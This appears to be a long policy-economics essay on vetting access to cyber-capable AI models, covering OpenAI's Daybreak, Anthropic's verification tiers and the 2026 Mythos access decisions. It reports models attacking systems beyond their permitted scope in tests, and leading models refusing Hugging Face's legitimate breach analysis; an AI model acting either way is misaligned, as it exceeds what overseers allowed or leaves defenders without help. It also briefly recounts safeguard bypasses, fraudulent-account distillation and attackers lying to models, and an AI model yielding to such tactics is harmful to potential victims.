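A provider or government could make requesters legally liable for any damage they cause, instead of holding a deposit. This works poorly if the requesters have little money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because a court can't collect more. Such people take too many risks and too little care.

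The same reasoning applies to a start-up that has access to a dangerous model and might let it leak by accident. Suppose the start-up has $100,000 and there is a 1% chance each year of a leak that does $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, but the start-up can expect to pay only $1,000. Better security would cost $5,000 and halve the risk. It would save potential victims $50,000 a year on average but save the start-up only $500, so the start-up has no financial reason to buy it.

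One remedy is to require buyers to have a minimum level of assets to pay for harm they cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that such a rule keeps out some people who would do more harm than good, but also some poor people whose activity is worthwhile. In his model, the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm. People whose assets fall just short of the harm bear nearly all of its expected cost, so very few of them take part when they shouldn't. Excluding them would prevent almost no harm and would block their worthwhile activities.

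This is a reason not to require the start-up to have $10 million in assets, but Shavell's model fits accidents better than crimes. It assumes that whoever causes harm always pays for it, up to the limit of their assets. If investigators trace only one leak in five, even a company with $10 million would pay, on average, for a fifth of the damage it causes. Shavell also assumes that wealth is unrelated to how much people gain from the activity. If the attackers with the most to gain are also the richest, an asset requirement will screen out few of them.

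Insurance can help those with few assets, because an annual premium is much smaller than the possible damage. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is $1,000. With compulsory cover of $500,000, the person pays a premium of $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. If the insurer can see how careful its customers are, it can reward good security with lower premiums. Otherwise, insurance makes customers less careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm they cause.

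An insurer could inspect a start-up's passwords and staff training, but would find it much harder to judge whether the start-up plans an attack. Compulsory insurance therefore suits accidental leaks better than deliberate misuse. It would also exclude some small defenders who can't afford the premium, though probably fewer than a $5 million deposit would.

Shavell also mentions making somebody with a contractual link to the injurer liable. If the law made AI providers pay for damage their customers do, a provider would have to weigh the gang's 500 against the 2,000 its victims stand to lose. It would then have a financial reason to apply the welfare rule and look for better evidence about its customers. But a provider's assets are limited too. Shavell's example is a power company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

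## Vetting applicants for cyber-capable models at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic ask applicants for evidence because a provider can't use a price or a deposit to distinguish a hospital from a gang of extortionists. Both companies run *trusted access* programmes, which give vetted requesters capabilities that the public doesn't get. Many of these are tools for *penetration testing*, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find weak points.

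The companies can't easily tell from a request alone whether it is good or bad. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code, and who may want to fix them or exploit them. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, adds in Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* that exploiting a bug can be a key step in confirming that it is real and worth fixing. A provider that looks only at the request will therefore refuse many defenders or help some attackers.

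### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and added *classifiers*, programs that automatically flag suspicious activity. These safeguards also hindered legitimate security work, so OpenAI offered to relax them for trusted users. In April it added tiers, with a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, at the top, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike among the first organisations to sign up.

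The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers since August. *Daybreak Blue* is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. *Daybreak Red* is for authorized attacks, such as penetration tests, and for writing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the company's models complied with advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

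| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue switches off the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses most of these requests, so Blue users gain almost nothing for this kind of work. OpenAI's own test covers only the most sensitive tasks, so it does not measure how much Blue helps with ordinary defence.

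On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety framework. The model went first to selected Red customers, with wider access to follow within weeks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. In late November, Red customers still needed separate approval for it.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be adults with a paid plan, to verify their identity and to sign in with a physical security key. Organisations may have to describe their security work, capabilities and the account they will use. For Red, OpenAI requires stronger verification. It considers the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can improve security for others. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

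Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers. OpenAI monitors their use. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorized to do, and by default accepts automated requests only from approved networks. Individuals who joined earlier had until 1 October to adopt security keys or lose access.

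Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on the more capable GPT-6 Astra or the newer 6.1 and 6.2 models. A Blue user who needs fewer refusals must therefore use an older model or apply for Red through an organisation.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme had one level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three tiers. The table follows the December edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

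| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work unlocked | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

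For Defense Access, an individual shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and attests to basic security controls, such as replacing the keys to its account every seven days. Red Team applicants must also attest to background checks on staff and controls on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application in depth with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for selected organisations, moved to the Specialized tier without a new review for current models.

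Anthropic also asks Red Team applicants for evidence of past work. A testing firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent client reference or report.

According to the October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic may refuse an organisation if it cannot confirm what the organisation does, or if it fears that somebody will divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI seems more willing to work with such bodies, at least for defence. It supplies NATO's communications agency, several European cyber agencies and Ukraine's digital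 ministry.

Anthropic normally retains data from approved users to detect misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees policy violations, and it may remove a company that serves customers through the programme without permission. If a Red Team or Specialized customer on its developer platform exceeds the limit on users, all of that customer's approved workspaces lose access until the number of users is back within the limit. Anthropic forbids even fully approved users from carrying out extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data.

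### When to approve an applicant

Let b be the benefit of approving an honest applicant and h the harm of approving a malicious one. If p is the probability, given the evidence, that the applicant is malicious, the expected benefit B is (1 − p)b and the expected harm H is ph. One more user takes up little capacity, so the basic rule B − H > λs becomes (1 − p)b > ph, or

p/(1 − p) < b/h.

The left side is the odds of misuse, meaning the number of malicious applicants for every honest one. The provider should approve an applicant if these odds are below the benefit divided by the harm.

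In this invented example, 1% of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and the harm from approving one is 1,000 times the benefit from approving an honest one. Approving an applicant is therefore worthwhile only if the odds that they are malicious are below 0.001. A check stops 90% of malicious applicants and passes 95% of honest ones, so passing it multiplies those odds by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. In the last column, the benefit of approving one honest applicant equals 1.

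| Independent checks passed | Honest applicants approved | Malicious applicants approved | Odds of misuse | Total benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 0.0101 | −90,100 |
| 1 | 9,405 | 10 | 0.00106 | −595 |
| 2 | 8,935 | 1 | 0.00011 | 7,935 |
| 3 | 8,488 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 8,388 |

One check stops nine in ten attackers, but the odds that an approved applicant is an attacker are still slightly too high to justify approval. A second check turns away another 470 honest applicants but makes approval clearly worthwhile. A third helps slightly, and a fourth would lose more benefit than the harm it prevented. These results depend heavily on how much harm an attacker would do. If that harm were 10,000 times the benefit of approving an honest applicant, two checks would not be quite enough.

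### Why a second check may add little

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, meaning an attacker who has passed one is no more likely than other attackers to pass the next. This is often false, because attackers imitate the applicants a provider wants. Someone whose false identity passes one document check will probably pass another.

In the example, ten attackers pass the first check. If six of them also pass the second, the total benefit minus harm is 2,935 instead of 7,935. If nine pass, it is slightly negative. If all ten pass, it is −1,065, which is worse than with one check because the second check stops only honest people.

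A second check adds more if it uses a different kind of evidence from the first. An identity document shows who someone is, while public credit for finding software flaws shows that they have done useful work. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An impostor would need time and money to build a year-old business with two certified testers. But a foreign intelligence service could afford to run a real company, and an honest firm could employ a dishonest tester. Anthropic also requires background checks on staff, which help more against dishonest testers than against intelligence services.

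Repeated applications can also weaken a check. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, which helps honest people who sent the wrong document. But if the provider ignored the first application when judging the second, the chance of an attacker in the example passing would rise from 10% to 19% over the two attempts. The odds of misuse among approved applicants would nearly double, to 0.0019. A reviewer should therefore ask what has changed since the refusal.

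### Access in smaller steps

A provider can set different limits on different model capabilities. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposes *differential access*, giving defenders better access to cyber capabilities than attackers can get. Developers would promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Even for the most dangerous capabilities, they would give some defenders priority, so that they can prepare before attackers obtain similar tools.

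The approval rule supports such levels because the ratio of benefit to harm differs between capabilities. The ratios below are invented, and the last column assumes independent checks like those in the earlier example.

| Capability | Harm divided by benefit | Highest acceptable odds of misuse | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a published flaw | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Writing an exploit | 1,000 | 0.001 | 2 |
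| Attacking a power grid's controls | 100,000 | 0.00001 | 4 |

If one decision covered all three, the provider would have to put everyone through four checks or expose the power grid to people who had passed none. Separate grants let a volunteer who maintains free software get help with published flaws without the scrutiny a grid tester needs.

Providers can separate capabilities by relaxing filters, as OpenAI does for Blue, or by training another model, as it did for Red. The results can differ widely, with completion rates of 2% and 95%. But OpenAI's specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter reports. Much of the benefit to Red customers comes from fewer refusals rather than greater skill.

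Both companies also limit what an approval covers. Anthropic relaxes only its cyber safeguards, so an approved penetration tester still faces the usual restrictions on biology. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects, so approving a company doesn't automatically give all its employees access.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models to store knowledge of a chosen subject, such as biology, in specific parameters that they could then delete. A provider might use a similar method to give vetted users the full model and everyone else a version without those parameters. Cyber skills may be harder to separate than biology, since finding a software flaw takes much of the same programming knowledge as fixing it.

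### How small risks add up

An applicant who passes the test still poses some risk. If each of 200 grants has an independent 0.1% chance of leading to misuse, the chance of at least one case is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. With 3,000 grants, the chance is 95%. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, so the company should probably expect some misuse even if its checks are very good.

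The benefits of good grants add up as the risks do, so the total risk is no reason to approve fewer people if each case of misuse harms different victims. The total matters more if the provider fears a single lasting leak. To keep the chance of any leak below 5% across 200 grants, the provider would have to keep the risk from each grant below about 0.026%.

The risk of misuse also depends on how many people get access through each grant. If every user at an approved company has a 0.1% chance of misusing the model, the chance that at least one of them does is about 7% with 75 users and 2.5% with 25. Anthropic's limits on the number of users therefore reduce a risk that checking the company's registration cannot detect.

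Even an honest user's model may attack a system it has no permission to touch. In OpenAI's tests without the usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its permitted scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. At those rates, a team running 1,000 tasks would expect about 0.7 such cases with the newer model and 55 with the older one. The tests may be harder than normal work, so these figures are not forecasts. Vetting applicants would not remove this risk, which depends on how OpenAI trains the model and how the customer isolates it.

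### Whom to check when checking is costly

Reviewers' time is scarce too. In December, Anthropic's Red Team reviews were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) examines whom a provider should check when each check uses resources and requesters pay nothing. In the model, the provider has one place to give, every requester wants it, and a check reveals the requester's true value.

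The best rule favours one requester, who gets the place without a check if nobody else claims a high enough value. Otherwise, the provider subtracts the cost of a check from each claimed value and checks the requester with the highest result, who gets the place if the claim is true. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because a false claim either makes no difference or leads to a check that exposes it.

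Suppose two requesters' values are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a check reduces the provider's gain by 0.08. The favourite should get the place unchecked unless the other claims more than 0.4. If the other is worth exactly 0.4, the better of the two is worth 0.58 on average, or 0.5 after subtracting 0.08 for the check. This equals the favourite's average value, so the provider does equally well with or without the check.

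| Rule | Average value after the cost of checks |
|---|---|
| Draw lots | 0.500 |
| Always check the higher claim | 0.587 |
| Favour one requester, with a limit of 0.4 | 0.608 |

A provider that can leave the place empty may do best by treating refusal as the favourite. In the earlier example, with 1% malicious applicants and harm of 1,000, an unchecked applicant is worth 0.99 − 10, or about −9, on average. The provider should then refuse everyone it hasn't checked, and a perfect check is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.99. If the harm were only 5, an unchecked applicant would be worth 0.94 on average, and a perfect check would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.05.

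This supports a quick review for defensive work and a long one for attacks on critical systems. However, in the model, a check is always right. A review that some attackers can pass is less useful, and spending more time on the same documents may not improve it.

### When withdrawal is the only penalty

A provider may learn the truth about a requester only after granting access. *Optimal Allocation with Ex Post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a provider that gives a prize to one of several requesters, later finds out whether the winner lied, and can take back only part of the benefit.

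Suppose the prize is 12 months' use of a cluster and the provider discovers any lies after three months. A team that exaggerated the value of its project keeps a quarter of the benefit. If honest teams with weak projects had less than a quarter of the chance that strong teams have, the weak teams would do better by lying. The provider must therefore give them at least a quarter of that chance. When there are many teams, the best rule shortlists every team above a certain standard and a quarter of those below it, then draws the winner at random.

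This approach is tolerable for lending out a cluster but not for granting access to a dangerous model. An attacker who needs access for only an afternoon keeps nearly all the benefit, so the provider could get attackers to apply truthfully only by approving admitted attackers nearly as often as hospitals. The provider therefore needs to do most of its checking before it grants access, even if it monitors users carefully afterwards.

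The threat of withdrawing access is more effective against requesters who want to keep it. Suppose access is worth $10,000 a month to a testing firm that expects to keep it for two years. If the firm could sell a flaw it has found for $50,000, with a 50% chance of getting caught, selling would lose it an average of $120,000 in future access. Future access works like a deposit, but an honest firm doesn't have to tie up any money. The loss deters the firm only if it can't return under another name.

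### Thousands of fraudulent accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. *Distillation* means training one model on the answers of another. Companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic forbids customers to distill Claude to build competing models.

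| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

The total comes to about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a limit on each account would have done little. Banning accounts one at a time is also slow. An operator with 24,000 accounts would still have some left after seven months if it lost 100 a day. Anthropic said that one network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once, so a provider has to look for groups of accounts that behave alike as well as for individual suspicious accounts.

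These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories it accuses. The accounts also gave ordinary access to Claude, so the episode is weak evidence of how many people get into a vetted programme by deception. But Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for security research programmes, among others, which suggests it saw a similar risk there. Anthropic can't recover the answers the laboratories have already collected.

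Anthropic now accepts only one application per organisation for its cyber programme, from an account owner or administrator. Checks on business registrations and testers' certificates make each extra identity harder to set up. These checks don't stop an approved firm from letting outsiders use its account, which is one reason both companies forbid sharing access and monitor its use.

Attackers can also lie to the model. In recent break-ins involving AI, they persuaded models that the work was legitimate and defensive, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. So a purpose stated in a prompt is no better evidence than one stated on an application form.

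### Defenders who are refused and attackers who are not

In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology. Leading American models declined to analyse data from the attack because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage".

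GLM-5.2 is a serious alternative for some of this work, and because it is an open-weight model, attackers can use it without passing anyone's vetting. It performed on a par with leading American models in two outside evaluations of investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Users can also remove an open-weight model's safety training, and its developer can't monitor what they do with it, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

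Security researchers also complain about the programmes themselves. Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat, told reporters that even with relaxed safeguards, the models' limits changed almost daily, which was driving serious researchers to models such as GLM. Paolo Stagno of CrowdFense finds vetting infantilizing. His team uses local models to find flaws and write exploits, partly because it fears that a sensitive discovery could leak through a cloud service. Faster approvals wouldn't remove that risk, because the companies must monitor users' activity to detect misuse.

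After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme and helped its teams use the models for defence. It introduced Daybreak Blue three weeks later, when many defenders were having requests refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidized access over six months. Local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others can register for it. The subsidy can help trustworthy defenders who are unable to pay, which vetting alone can't do.

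Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the July case. It says it wants its programme to give these capabilities to defenders as widely as it responsibly can, and that its public models are sufficient for everyday work such as reviewing code. It also admits that approved users may still be refused by mistake while it improves its safeguards.

The approval rule helps show when the complaint is right. If attackers can already use an open-weight model, a provider should count only the extra harm they could do with the restricted one. Suppose the open model lets them do 80% of the harm, so the extra harm falls from 1,000 to 200. If the benefit to an honest user is still 1, the acceptable odds of misuse rise from 0.001 to 0.005, and a single check is enough. But if the open model also gives defenders 80% of the benefit, the extra benefit falls to 0.2 and the acceptable odds return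 to 0.001.

So the complaint is strongest where attackers can use open-weight models more easily than defenders can. A defender's employer may ban Chinese models, for example, or lack the hardware to run them. The complaint is also strong for tasks that open models do just as well, since refusing to help with them prevents little harm and wastes the defender's time. The case for restriction is better when the restricted model can do much more than open models can. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, though outsiders have done little to verify its results.

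In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls all attempts at control futile, including limits on who may use a model, because most apply in only one country and don't affect models that people run themselves. This seems too strong if a delay of a few months gives defenders time to repair software. OpenAI, which already expected cyber-capable open-weight models to arrive soon when it launched the programme, makes roughly this argument for giving defenders access first, but a delay helps only if enough of them get access during it.

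Max Justicz, a robotics executive with a hobbyist's interest in security, used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue to find a severe flaw that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu. The model took two hours, and the software's maintainers have since fixed the flaw. Justicz told Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, that he had joined the programme by uploading a photo of his driver's licence, and that OpenAI appeared to have since made Blue worse at finding vulnerabilities. Tighter limits on Blue would make such flaws harder to find for malicious users with a valid licence, but also for hobbyists who want to report them.

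## Who was given Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026, it chose the first users itself and took no applications, although any adult with a paid plan could apply for Daybreak Blue. It invited those users to *Project Glasswing*, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. In June, the US government halted access to the newest version, Mythos 5, and then decided which organisations could regain access. It also approved the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

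| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic opens Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more | About 200, once the new ones meet its security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to partners and Fable 5 to everyone | Some partners for Mythos 5, the public for Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models | Nobody |
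| 26 June | The government approves "trusted partners" for Mythos 5 | More than 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls | The public regains Fable 5 the next day |
| 21 August | Anthropic runs its code scanner on Mythos 5 | Business customers get the results but not the model |
| October | Anthropic opens applications for Mythos 5.1 | Organisations that pass its vetting |

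Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that block most cybersecurity and biology work.

### The first 200 partners

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that the launch partners also included Google, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got the first version, Mythos Preview. They could use it to scan their own systems and open-source code, and Anthropic expected the partners to share what they learned.

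Anthropic soon wanted to add roughly 70 companies, for a total of about 120. The White House objected because it feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. A small group of unauthorized users had already gained access to the model in April, which made officials more anxious about expanding access.

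On 2 June, Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Many supply power, water, healthcare or communications, or maintain code that others rely on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

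This criterion measures how much is at stake, but not how much access would reduce the risk. In a hypothetical example, a company with 100 million users already has excellent security, and Mythos would lower its yearly chance of a major attack by 0.1 percentage points. A neglected supplier with 5 million users would lower its chance by 4 points. Access would spare an average of 100,000 people a year from an attack in the first case and 200,000 in the second. Anthropic's criterion would favour the first company, although access would protect more people at the second. A large number of users also doesn't show whether an organisation would guard its access well, so Anthropic needed separate security requirements.

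### Danger or lack of compute

The White House objected to wider access to Mythos over both limited compute and misuse, and more chips would have addressed only the first objection. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, adds that they feared new users would limit the government's access to Mythos. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos.

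Amodei rejected a broader version of this criticism in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang published in June. Asked about overloaded servers, he denied that Anthropic had bought "too little compute by any reasonable standard". He said demand had grown much faster than the company had planned for, and he thought finding more capacity "might just take a month or two".

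This answer was about Anthropic's purchases as a whole, not Mythos. It does not contradict the officials, because a company can order a sensible amount of compute and still run short for a few months. Anthropic was limiting its customers' usage at peak hours that spring. Both sides also had an interest in what they said, since the officials wanted fast service for their agencies and Amodei wanted customers to trust his company's supply.

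Even a real shortage would have been a weak reason to refuse all 70 companies. Suppose Anthropic can supply 100 units of compute, the government needs 20, and each partner wants one. Adding 70 partners to the existing 50 raises total demand from 70 units to 140. If Anthropic then cuts everyone by the same proportion, the government gets only about 14 units. Anthropic could instead reserve 20 units for the government and give each partner two thirds of a unit. The 50 existing partners would together lose about 17 units, and the 70 new ones would gain about 47.

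By 9 June, a shortage of compute no longer explained the limit on access to Mythos 5 very well. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public that day, and serving it takes the same kind of capacity as serving Mythos 5. Scanning a large codebase uses far more compute than an ordinary conversation, but a company that can serve a model to the public can probably find capacity for another hundred organisations. Anthropic withheld the version without safeguards from the public, so by then it was limiting access mainly because that version was dangerous.

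### When to admit the next partner

In its June announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Every week of delay therefore left defenders with less time to use their advantage.

Suppose that a new partner brings a benefit of b per week by finding and fixing flaws, and an expected loss of r per week because somebody may misuse the model through its account. Both end after T weeks, when attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. A partner that joins in week t is then worth

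(b − r) × (T − t).

If b is greater than r, each week of delay loses b − r, so the provider should admit the partner immediately. If r is greater, it should never admit the partner. The table uses invented figures and a 26-week window.

| Decision | Total value if b = 3 and r = 1 | Total value if b = 3 and r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Admit now | 52 | −26 |
| Admit after 8 weeks | 36 | −18 |
| Never admit | 0 | 0 |

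In the last column, waiting reduces the loss, but refusing would avoid it entirely. The length of the window doesn't change the decision, only how much is lost if the decision is wrong. A month's delay loses a sixth of a good partner's value if rivals catch up in six months, and a twelfth if they take a year.

Waiting can be worthwhile if the provider learns something in the meantime. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be careful, with a net value of 2 per week, or careless, with a net value of −4. Admitting it now for 26 weeks is worth −26 on average. If a four-week security review reveals the candidate's type, the provider can admit it only if it is careful, for an expected value of 0.5 × 2 × 22 = 22. If a careless candidate's net value were −1 per week instead, admitting the candidate now would be worth 13, and the review would be worthwhile only if it took less than 13 weeks.

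The White House's objection was useful if Anthropic spent the extra weeks checking the candidates or improving its safeguards. Otherwise, the delay would have shortened good partners' head start and only postponed the harm from bad ones.

#### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that r is the same every week. This is reasonable if outsiders get a partner's password, because Anthropic can close the account when it notices. But if a technique leaks and attackers can use it until rivals catch up, an early leak does more harm than a late one. Suppose a partner that joins with x weeks left has a benefit of 3x and an expected harm of 0.05x². The harm grows with the square of x because both the chance of a leak and the time to exploit it grow with x.

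| Weeks left when the partner joins | Benefit | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 156 | 135 | 21 |
| 30 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 26 | 78 | 34 | 44 |

With a year's lead, the provider should now wait 22 weeks even if it learns nothing, but with a six-month lead it should admit the partner immediately. A short lead therefore favours quick admission under both assumptions.

The benefit per week also varies. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic described checking, reporting and fixing them as the bottleneck. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei said in May that only a small fraction of the flaws had been fixed. If maintainers can fix 100 flaws a week and already receive 300 reports, another partner that only sends reports just adds to the unfixed flaws that could leak. A company that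 repairs its own code would still help, which supports Anthropic's decision to admit many software vendors in June.

New compute is another reason to wait. If chips are fully used now but more arrive next month, the shadow price of serving a partner will fall, and a partner not worth serving today may be worth serving then. In the first formula, nothing about the partner improves with time.

The provider also has to estimate T. At the May event, Amodei said other leading laboratories were one to three months behind Anthropic and Chinese models were perhaps 6 to 12 months behind. The Edge Singapore reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in April that American AI was only three to six months ahead of China's. In July, less than four months after Glasswing began, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models, according to Axios'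 *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). General performance is only a rough guide to skill at finding software flaws, however.

A competitor's model ends the window only if attackers can use it. Lichtenberg notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed almost as well as Mythos in a British government test of a complete cyberattack, but OpenAI reserved a version with fewer safeguards for vetted defenders. The window can also reopen when the provider releases a better model. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, so partners with the newer model may again find flaws that attackers cannot.

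### The suspension of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US government ordered it to withhold both from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not give specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned the models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) called this the first use of export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

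The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could also write the exploit code.

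If so, access to Fable 5 added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also reviewed an analysis of the research and saw no risk beyond those posed by other public models. Officials were also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Comparing Fable 5 with other public models does not address that concern, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.

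Nationality was a poor test of trustworthiness. The order excluded Anthropic's foreign engineers and the foreign partners the company had just chosen, but it would have let American criminals keep using Fable 5.

Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Engadget reported that the approval covered more than 100 US institutions. About 200 organisations had used some version of Mythos earlier in June, but it is unclear how many already had Mythos 5. Some of the organisations left out were abroad, and Anthropic was still negotiating over them when the government lifted its controls on 30 June.

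The more dangerous model therefore returned before the safer one. This order makes sense if the government was judging users rather than models. It could examine a hundred organisations but not the general public, so for Fable 5 it had to rely on the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more of ordinary users' harmless coding requests.

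Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The testing may well improve safety. But smaller companies might not be able to spare the compute, so such commitments could become a barrier to entry if regulators came to expect them from everyone.

### Results without the model

From August, Anthropic let business customers use Mythos 5 without direct access to it, through Claude Security, a tool that scans code and proposes repairs. It also began working with security firms to build the model into their products. Anthropic justified this in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) by arguing that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. Someone who receives only a suggested repair can't ask for an attack instead.

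This changes the decision about the next partner, because a partner too risky for direct access may be safe enough for the scanner. Some risk remains, since a scan returns detailed findings about flaws. Anthropic intends the tool for code that customers own, but anyone can copy open-source code, so an attacker with a business account might scan a program that thousands of companies run. The defence is to fix the flaws in such programs before attackers can use them. Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source projects do this.

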